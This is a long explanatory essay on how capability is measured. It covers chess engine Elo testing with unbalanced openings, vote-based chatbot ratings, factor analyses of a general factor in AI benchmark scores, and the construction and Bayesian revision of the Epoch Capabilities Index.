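Chess testers get fewer draws by starting games from positions in which White is already clearly better. Each engine plays both sides. In *UHO 2022 Openings released*, Pohl took such positions from human games and compared Stockfish 14.1 with KomodoDragon 2.6. With ordinary openings, Stockfish led by 26 points and about 90% of games were draws. With moderately unbalanced openings, it led by over 90 points and about 57% of games were draws. When White's advantage was larger still, the lead shrank to 65 points because each engine tended to win whenever it had White.

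These openings are now standard in much engine testing. Stockfish's developers adopted them in August 2021 (Pohl, *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, 2021). Even so, 63.4% of the 39,000 games in Pohl's current Stockfish list were draws, and Black won only 41 games. Kaufman pointed out in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021) that if some testers on a shared list use unbalanced openings and others don't, the rating differences will mostly reflect the mix of openings.

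The Stockfish project's wiki page *Useful data* compares the strength of versions 17 and 14 in three ways. The last row shows how many times as much thinking time version 14 needs to play as well as version 17.

| Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with ordinary openings | 108 points | 72 points |
| Lead with unbalanced openings | 165 points | 164 points |
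| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs | about 6 times | about 16 times |

In slower games, the newer version's lead shrinks, stays the same or grows, depending on the row. The 16 is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap in the listed results was eightfold, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead at that handicap in the 60-second games. The older version had drawn level at eightfold in the 10-second games, so the direction of the difference between the two time limits is solid.

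### What a doubling of thinking time buys

Thinking time is a convenient stand-in for computing power, and engine testers have measured many times how much it improves play. In *Doubling of time control*, a tester who posts as fastgm matched the engine Komodo 9.3 against itself, giving one side twice as much time, and played 3,000 games for each doubling. The eight successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points, for a total of 766. A straight-line extrapolation from the first three would have given about 1,040.

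Stockfish shows the same pattern. According to *Useful data*, eight times the thinking time, or three doublings, adds about 393 points in 10-second games and 218 in 60-second games. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which draws on more than 110,000 games, also found that the gain per doubling shrinks until the curve is almost flat, though it had only a few hundred games at the highest setting.

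One participant in fastgm's thread took the shrinking gains as proof of a flaw in Elo, since an engine with an hour to think obviously plays better than one with a second. Another replied that only the differences shrink and the total keeps rising. Both are right, but the size of the gains also depends on the draw rate, not just on whether the engine is running out of better moves. Pohl, in *Anti Draw Openings*, reports a test by Andreas Strangmueller in which Stockfish 13 ran on 32 processor threads against 16. Doubling the threads added 20 points with ordinary openings and 64 with strongly unbalanced ones.

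Top chess engines can still gain rating points from more thinking time. *Useful data* records a gain of 29 points for Stockfish 17.1 from 20% more time, in a test where just under half the games were draws. Uri Blass's March 2026 claim, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubled speed is therefore wrong in general, though it may be close to true for long games from ordinary openings.

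Better software also continues to raise the ratings. The Stockfish team reports that version 19 is rated up to 44 points higher than version 18. The gain is 30 points in Pohl's list, where Stockfish's rating rose by 94 points between the versions of June 2023 and September 2026, or roughly 30 a year.

### Ratings from votes

LMArena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, applies the Bradley–Terry model to chatbots. A visitor types a request, two unnamed systems answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or for a tie. The site uses these votes to estimate each system's strength, which it converts into a rating on an Elo-like scale. A system rated 100 points above another should get about 64% of the votes between them, with ties counting half, on the site's mix of requests and voters.

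A rating based on votes is very different from a success rate. Suppose that A and B both answer 90% of requests well, and that votes on those split evenly. On the remaining 10%, only A is right, and every voter notices. A then gets 55% of the votes and a 35-point lead, the same as the engine that wins a tenth of its games and draws the rest. For a customer whose work consists of those hard requests, only A is useful. Another pair of systems could be 35 points apart because one of them has a friendlier tone.

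LMArena's voters often can't check an answer. Someone who asks for a long proof or a large program may have to judge it by appearances. In 2024, LMArena's operators found that voters favoured longer answers and heavier formatting, and they introduced an adjustment for both. The adjustment makes the ratings fairer, but a vote is still an opinion about an answer. If both systems fail at a task, one may still win the vote, and the rating won't show that it failed. Measuring how often a system completes a task requires running it on the task and checking the results.

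The choice of opponents affects ratings here, as in the rock, paper and scissors example. Developers enter several versions of the same system, and voters with different tastes can easily produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Why the number works in chess

Chess ratings are based on game results, which come very close to measuring the ability people care about, because a good player is one who wins games and the rules decide who won. Engines beat humans partly because they never blunder, so someone who admires deep plans may think the rating gives too much credit for avoiding mistakes. That objection doesn't matter to a player who only wants to know who will win.

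The test also gets harder without anyone writing new questions, because each stronger engine is a stronger opponent for the next one. Old engines still run exactly as they did, so testers can replay any weak comparison in a chain. Games take so little computing power that Pohl plays 3,000 long ones in five days on notebook computers.

A programming benchmark does not get harder as the systems that take it improve, so people have to keep writing harder tasks and placing them on the same scale as the old ones. The benchmark can be treated as an opponent. A system that solves 80% of the tasks has 4 to 1 odds of beating it, and one that solves 50% has even odds, so the first is four times as strong in the Bradley–Terry sense. That ratio measures success on those tasks, and whether it also applies to a programmer's work is a separate question. That question does not arise in chess, where the rules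 define what counts as winning.

Chess ratings also cover only one activity. Stockfish cannot play Go or write a letter, and nobody uses its rating to predict how well it would do at either. A general capability score is informative only if systems that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others.

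## The common factor in test scores: one dimension or several

People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, influenced scores on very different tests. Psychologists call the pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold.

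A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that the pattern holds across cultures and that g predicts school results, job performance and health. Both papers look for the same pattern in AI systems.

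### Extracting a common factor

Suppose a group of people take tests of vocabulary, spatial puzzles and memory. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with spatial puzzles and 0.48 with memory, and spatial puzzles correlate 0.42 with memory. Factor analysis treats each score as the sum of two parts. One part is a factor common to all the tests, multiplied by a number called the test's loading, and the other is unique to that test. If the unique parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

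Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce all three correlations, since 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42. An analyst who has only the correlations can recover the loadings from them. For example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the vocabulary loading. Three tests usually yield three loadings even if the one-factor model is wrong, so the analyst needs a fourth test to check the model. If the model is right, the fourth test's correlations with the other three must all imply the same loading for it.

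The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. Ilić and Gignac give 40% to 50% as typical for people.

Principal component analysis is a related method that includes the unique parts. It puts all the tests on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. For these three tests, the first component explains 66% of the variance, compared with 50% for the factor. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would explain a third. Some studies also report a factor's share of the common variance only, which leaves out the unique parts and gives an even higher figure. A percentage therefore means little unless the study also reports the method and the number of tests.

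The analyst also has to decide how many dimensions to keep. A common method, parallel analysis, keeps only those that explain more variance than their counterparts in random data of the same shape. Ilić and Gignac note that it gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases.

### A common factor without a common ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can all correlate positively (a "positive manifold") without any general ability. If a mind has 100 small, independent skills and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between tests in people, and factor analysis of such tests would find a strong general factor.

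Other explanations don't require a single cause either. In the theory of mutualism, abilities that start out separate help one another grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes people to do well. Psychometric g is well established, but the correlations alone cannot establish that psychological g exists.

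### What an IQ of 200 would mean

An IQ score is a rank converted to a position on a bell curve. In the classical method, test-makers give the test to a sample of people, the norming sample, and rank their total scores. They assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of the sample gets 115, which is one standard deviation above the mean.

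| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |

In a norming sample of 2,000 people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149. Ranking all of the roughly eight billion people alive would extend the scale only to about 195. No norming sample can give content to an IQ of 200, because the number describes a rank in a population nine times as large as the world's. (Older reports of children with an IQ of 200 used a different definition, in which a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200.)

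If an AI system outscored everyone in the sample used to norm an IQ test, the conversion from rank to IQ would give it no number. Test-makers could write harder questions and use item response theory to estimate the system's ability, but the estimate would depend on the assumed link function instead of on a rank among people.

The bell curve also sets the spacing between scores inside the range. The 15 IQ points from 100 to 115 and the 15 from 130 to 145 count as equal amounts of intelligence only by convention. The first step goes from the 50th percentile to the 84th, and the second goes from about the 98th to the 99.9th.

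### How many dimensions AI test scores have

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor study, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three moderately correlated factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistics, as one might expect with only 29 language models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

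Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the corresponding figure for humans.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that directly measured next-word prediction, and those tasks formed the language-modelling factor. Ilić and Gignac included none, so that factor could not appear. Nine of their 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and its three sets of knowledge questions correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly attributes conflicting results to test batteries that cover too few aspects of ability.

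Later studies, which draw on several sources of data, mostly find one large dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Krakauer used scores from developers' reports and outside testers. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every system. *AI Cartography* (2026), by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, used answers to individual questions from a public leaderboard of downloadable models.

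| Study | AI systems | Tests | Variance explained by the first dimension | Dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (all three factors: 82%) | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | A general one and a narrower one |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% | One, and a borderline second |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | One |
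| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | One |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | One |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Not comparable | A general one and one per benchmark |

Krakauer's 90% comes from only five benchmarks, so it is not good evidence of a stronger general factor than Zhu's 79%. Two of the studies used Artificial Analysis data, so they are not independent confirmations. Zhu's sample of 96 systems contains only 89 distinct models, because some were run at more than one level of reasoning effort.

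Hardy and colleagues tested the one-factor model most directly, by comparing six possible structures. One had a single general factor. Another, called a bifactor model, let each answer depend on the general factor and on a second factor specific to the benchmark it came from. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, both left out of the fit, the single-factor model assigned the correct answer a higher probability of being correct 90% of the time and the bifactor model did so 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

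By that measure, one number summarizes the scores fairly well. But the single factor was worse at describing the correlations between questions, and Hardy and colleagues call the assumption of a single dimension untenable. Even their more complex structures left some correlations unexplained. The difference matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, while about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there.

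Zhu reached a similar result with a different method. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu then hid the scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work or office-style tasks and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors also did better on most of the other benchmarks. This advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which worked best overall, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. A second or third dimension can therefore improve predictions slightly even when it is too weak to pass a statistical test for a separate factor.

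The number of factors found also depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used looser rules than parallel analysis and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

### Claudiness

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis gave positive weights to benchmarks of computer use and long tasks, and negative weights to benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five systems that scored highest on this component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", were all versions of Claude, the model family made by Anthropic. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

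The component was barely larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports its existence with separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general score implied, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

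The second component, Claudiness, seems to reflect one company's priorities more than a basic division of ability. If Anthropic had concentrated on mathematics, the component's weights might have been quite different. A forecaster predicting how well a system will program should still consider it, because two systems with the same general score can differ predictably.

### Why the scores move together

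Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

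A shared upward trend can produce a large common factor by itself. Suppose programming and translation scores are uncorrelated among systems released in the same year, with a standard deviation of half a point each, and developers raise both averages by one point a year. Across five years of releases, the two scores will correlate at 0.89.

Two studies tried to remove the effect of release date. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from five benchmarks, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, with an average remaining correlation of 0.71. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was so large that the true drop could be zero. In both studies, much of the common factor remained after the adjustment. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes some real progress, because later systems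 really are better.

The scale of training is another possible explanation for the common factor. Larger models usually do better on almost every test, so a factor extracted from models of very different sizes may mostly reflect size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factors found in earlier studies do mostly reflect size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose more strongly and consistently with size than the benchmark-specific factors did. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) explained only about a quarter of the variance in general ability.

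Kearns's remedy is a model that allows for measurement error and in which size affects several underlying abilities, which in turn affect test scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models that used principal components. Size accounts for much of the common factor, but this doesn't settle whether size improves one ability or many at once.

AI systems also learn from similar material in similar ways. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that scores look one-dimensional because language models all begin by learning to predict internet text. If so, the common factor partly measures how well a system has absorbed that text. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill gained from training on related material.

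Changing one thing at a time would give better evidence. If training a model only on programming also made it better at law and medicine, that would support the deep explanation. Comparisons between existing models give weaker evidence, and some of it points to trade-offs. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. Hardy and colleagues found that a common form of instruction training was associated with much better results on the specific skill of following instructions, but worse results on the specific skill of reasoning about stories.

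Epoch AI proposes testing systems on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the general score still predicts the results. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the training data contained. Benchmarks on which the best systems do badly also attract more attention, which could make the general score look less useful than it is.

The cause of the common factor hardly matters for a forecast about next month's systems, because the general score will predict well as long as developers carry on as before. It matters a great deal for a forecast ten years ahead. If the common factor depends on developers' choices, an ability they stop funding will fall behind the general score, and the score will no longer predict that ability reliably.

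### Other ranges and other populations

The strength of a common factor depends on which systems take the tests. Two tests might correlate at 0.8 because both measure the same ability, with some unrelated noise in each. Among systems whose ability has half the standard deviation, with the same amount of noise, the correlation would drop to 0.5. The tests would still measure the same ability in the same way, but the systems would differ less in that ability.

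Krakauer reports that, on four older benchmarks, the first component explained less of the variance over time. It explained 92% among systems released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% for the period after that, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer sees the decline as a sign of growing specialisation. But the last figure comes from four systems, and by then the best systems were near the ceiling on some of the benchmarks, where the remaining differences in scores are mostly noise. With systems from all periods pooled, the first component still explained 93%.

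Krakauer also removes the first component from five benchmarks and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from the method. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each system's average, and the five remainders must then add up to about zero. If they have similar spreads, their average correlation must be about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science questions and school arithmetic with short programming problems, but 19 systems are too few to be sure of either.

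Something similar may happen among people. A 1989 study by Detterman and Daniel, cited by Ilić and Gignac, found that mental tests correlate most strongly in groups with low IQs. If AI systems follow the same pattern, a factor estimated mostly from weaker systems will be less reliable for the strongest ones, the ones forecasters care about. Zhu's 79%, from a leaderboard captured in July 2026, suggests that recent systems' scores still shared one common factor, at least on the tests that testers chose to run.

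### People and AI systems on one axis

AI systems differ from people in what they find difficult much more than they differ from one another. Suppose an ordinary person scores 90% on a set of visual puzzles and 25% on a graduate-level science exam, while an AI system scores 30% and 90%. On any single scale where higher capability means higher expected scores, the person would have to rank above the system to match the puzzle results and below it to match the exam results. No choice of difficulty, slope or link function can fit both. A fitting program might give the person and the system the same capability and predict about 60% on each test, which is far from all four actual scores.

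The Epoch Capabilities Index is based on an IRT model fitted to AI systems' results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that difficulty in this index means difficulty for AI systems. A puzzle that almost anyone can solve may therefore count as harder than an exam that most people would fail.

A version of the index from August 2026 replaces the single capability with four skills, which each benchmark can draw on in different proportions. It also includes nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The analysts named each skill based on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks done with tools), and legacy question answering. The four-skill version was much better than a single-skill version at predicting individual scores that the analysts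 had hidden.

On the scientific axis, the best AI systems ranked above every human group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the best system in the data scored 94.6%, experts in the relevant field 81.2%, and skilled people from outside it 22%, which is slightly worse than guessing. On fluid intelligence, the best systems ranked above average people but below experts in most runs of the model. That result is dated, given GPT-6 Astra's later performance on ARC-AGI-3.

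The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with stated prior assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each ability. The assumptions matter a great deal because only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The analysts therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and favored estimates in which each new model in a family was better than the last.

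With both assumptions in place, all ten runs produced the same four skills, but four of the runs put the human groups in different positions. In those four runs, the best AI systems were still below average people on fluid intelligence. The legacy axis provides almost no information about recent systems because no one had run its main benchmarks on them. The study is good evidence that describing people and AI together takes more than one axis, though it only weakly supports four as the right number.

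To fit a single axis to both people and AI systems, the same analysts left out eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. The resulting scale can show AI systems overtaking one human group after another, but it excludes the tests on which people had the clearest advantage.

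## The Epoch Capabilities Index: placing many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes the single large dimension that most factor studies find in AI test scores, and uses it to put systems and benchmarks from different years on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind paid for the study, and its systems are in the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that no single number captures everything a system can do, but they chose one to see whether the simplest version of the idea would give sensible results.

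### From scattered scores to one scale

Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about 80% were missing. They left out systems with three or fewer scores, which do little to link the benchmarks.

Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, in the same way for every system. The other scores came from outside sources, where the prompts and tools often varied between systems. When a system had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues took the highest. The best of several noisy results tends to be too high, so this rule slightly favors systems that people tested most often.

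The formula is the basic IRT model, σ(α(C − D)), with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The computer starts with every capability C and difficulty D at 0 and every slope α at 1. It then adjusts them by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Because of the squaring, one miss of 20 percentage points counts as much as four misses of 10. A small penalty on large values, called regularization, keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where the data hardly constrain them, as with a system that gets nearly everything right.

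The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknowns. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by fixing the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark from 2019, at 0 and its slope at 1. There are about five scores for each remaining unknown. On this scale, Claude 2.0 is at 1.40, GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the estimates very little.

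The public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues list two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81 and 1.97, so one of their units equals about 24 or 29 index points, depending on the release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the number of benchmarks as nearly 40, and the index now uses 41.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. As with other IRT scores, this equal spacing comes from the assumed curve, not the test results. It also doesn't always match people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues added data from before 2023, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many users were less impressed by the second. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made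 the change feel smaller, or that the sparse early data put GPT-3 in the wrong place.

### Which scores the fit gets wrong

R² is the share of the variation in actual scores that the predictions account for. It averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The first group includes the second, so benchmarks with 26 to 40 scores must average less than 0.71. Across the whole table, predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

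Some of the formula's errors fit the "Claudiness" pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the formula predicts too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini systems do better than predicted and several Claude systems do worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

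Such a pattern can mislead a buyer even when the general score is accurate. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra gets 164 and Fable 5.1 gets 167. A buyer who used the general score to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

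The estimated rate of progress is more robust than the individual predictions. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any small group of benchmarks. The test can't detect a bias that all the benchmarks share, and Ho and colleagues think their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

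They also looked for signs that developers tune their systems to well-known tests. They estimated capabilities separately from nine benchmarks for which a major developer had published a score and ten for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress, but about one in five random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large. Epoch AI still sees some evidence that the developers of open-weight systems, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those systems are behind.

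### What gets lost when a benchmark counts as one question

MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but Ho and colleagues use only each system's average score. This is reasonable because developers often publish only the average, and requiring answers to individual questions would have excluded many benchmarks. However, two systems that score 60% look identical even if they solved different questions. The fit also cannot reveal a faulty question, which would show up in question-level data as one that strong systems miss and weak ones get right.

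The weights also become arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, the benchmark would count roughly twice without any new testing.

A benchmark's overall score may also not follow a logistic curve, even if every question in it does. Suppose half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 10, all with a slope of 1. A system with capability 3 answers most of the easy half correctly and almost none of the hard half, and scores 48%. A system with capability 7 scores 52%. The score barely moves over those four units of capability and then climbs again, which no single logistic curve can reproduce. A forecaster who saw only the flat stretch might conclude that progress had stopped.

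The slope therefore has a different meaning here from the one it has in a school exam. For a whole benchmark, it mostly reflects how widely the difficulties of the questions are spread. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and a system needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on it. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and takes about 13. The formula gives these expected scores, including some for index values that only the newest systems have reached:

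| Index score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 95% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI is much better than WeirdML at distinguishing an ECI of 140 from 150, but WeirdML is more useful at the top of the range. Even there, expected WeirdML scores differ by only four percentage points between the last two rows, which are five ECI points apart.

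### New benchmarks that nearly every system fails

New benchmarks are usually very hard, so almost all early scores are near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, and its estimates for them are also much less certain.

Such scores give only a rough estimate of a benchmark's difficulty. Suppose systems at capabilities 2 and 2.5 score 1% and 2% on a new benchmark. The only logistic curve through both points has a difficulty of 5.3. If the second system had scored 3%, the difficulty would be 4.1. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer would have moved the estimate by 1.2 units, more than two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

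Stray points can also push the estimate upward. Suppose two systems should score 1% and 3%, but lucky guesses or a few easy questions raise their scores to 2% and 4%. The estimated difficulty then rises from 4.1 to 4.7, even though both systems did better, because the curve through the two scores is shallower and reaches 50% at a higher capability.

The estimate of a benchmark's difficulty improves once some systems score in the middle of its range. Until then, the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is itself an extrapolation. Forecasters should be wary of using the capability trend to predict the year when systems will reach that difficulty, since they could do well on the benchmark much earlier.

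The strongest systems have the opposite problem, because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, most benchmarks in the index were below that system's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score. The uncertainty can also be larger above the score than below it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends almost twice as far up as down. This would be expected if the system's successes rule out low scores but few of its results rule out high ones.

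### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between systems as the reasons. In the original paper, a system's error bar shows how far its capability can be moved before the fit gets 5% worse. This measures sensitivity and cannot be converted into a probability that one system is ahead of another.

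The new method keeps the logistic formula but replaces the single best fit with many plausible ones. Its priors for capability and difficulty are deliberately weak, treating all values in a very wide range as equally plausible. It then draws at least 4,000 sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which sets that explain the benchmark scores better appear more often. A system's published score is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

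The probability that one system is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it has the higher capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,900 of 4,000 draws, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The 72% figure concerns the positions of Astra and Opus 5.5 on one general scale, so Astra would not necessarily beat Opus 5.5 on 72% of tasks. The figure is conditional on the existence of that scale, the logistic curve and the choice of benchmarks. Lee's figures for software engineering put Fable 5.1 three points ahead of Astra, which is compatible with near-certainty that Astra has the higher general score.

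Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stay at their fixed scores, so these two systems have no intervals. Their test results were no less noisy than the other systems', but that noise appears in the other systems' intervals, which describe positions relative to the two anchors.

The scores of systems stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Individual scores can move further. Lee gave Astra a score of 166, for example, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. The change of method may not account for all of that difference, because Epoch AI refits the whole table whenever new results come in, which can change a system's score even if nobody has retested it.

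The published score also describes a somewhat idealized system, because Epoch AI combines the results from a system's different thinking-effort settings and takes the best score on each benchmark. A user who uses only one setting may get weaker performance than the score suggests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which presents the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-skill version of the index, instead treats each setting as a separate test-taker.

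### What to do with a perfect score

The revised method assumes that scores vary around their expected value according to a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 but cannot handle a score of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore clips scores of 100% to 99.9% and scores of 0% to 0.1% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the results depend on this choice.

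The logistic curve explains much of the sensitivity. If we use only ARC-AGI, ignore noise and calculate capability from the score, 99% corresponds to 167 on the index, 99.9% to 178 and 99.99% to 189. In all three cases the system answered everything correctly, and the analyst chose which score below 100% to enter. Each extra nine adds 11 points on ARC-AGI and 29 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

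Real test results rarely justify an accuracy figure with so many nines. A system with a true accuracy of 97% has about a 5% chance of answering 100 out of 100 questions correctly. On the ARC-AGI curve, 97% corresponds to an index score of 162, so a perfect result on a 100-question test is compatible with any index score from about 162 upward.

The assumption about noise matters as well. *A benchmark is a sensor* works out how precisely one benchmark determines a system's index score, using a toy model in which the noise is the same at every level. Epoch AI's method makes the noise shrink as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. The next table compares the two assumptions for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the middle of the range:

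| Expected score | Uncertainty in index points, constant noise | Uncertainty in index points, shrinking noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 48 | 10 |

A score of 99% is almost useless for placing a system on the scale if noise is constant, but still quite informative if noise shrinks as scores approach 100%. Noise from luck does shrink, since a system that knows nearly every answer has few questions left to be lucky on. But the effect of a faulty answer key does not shrink as systems improve.

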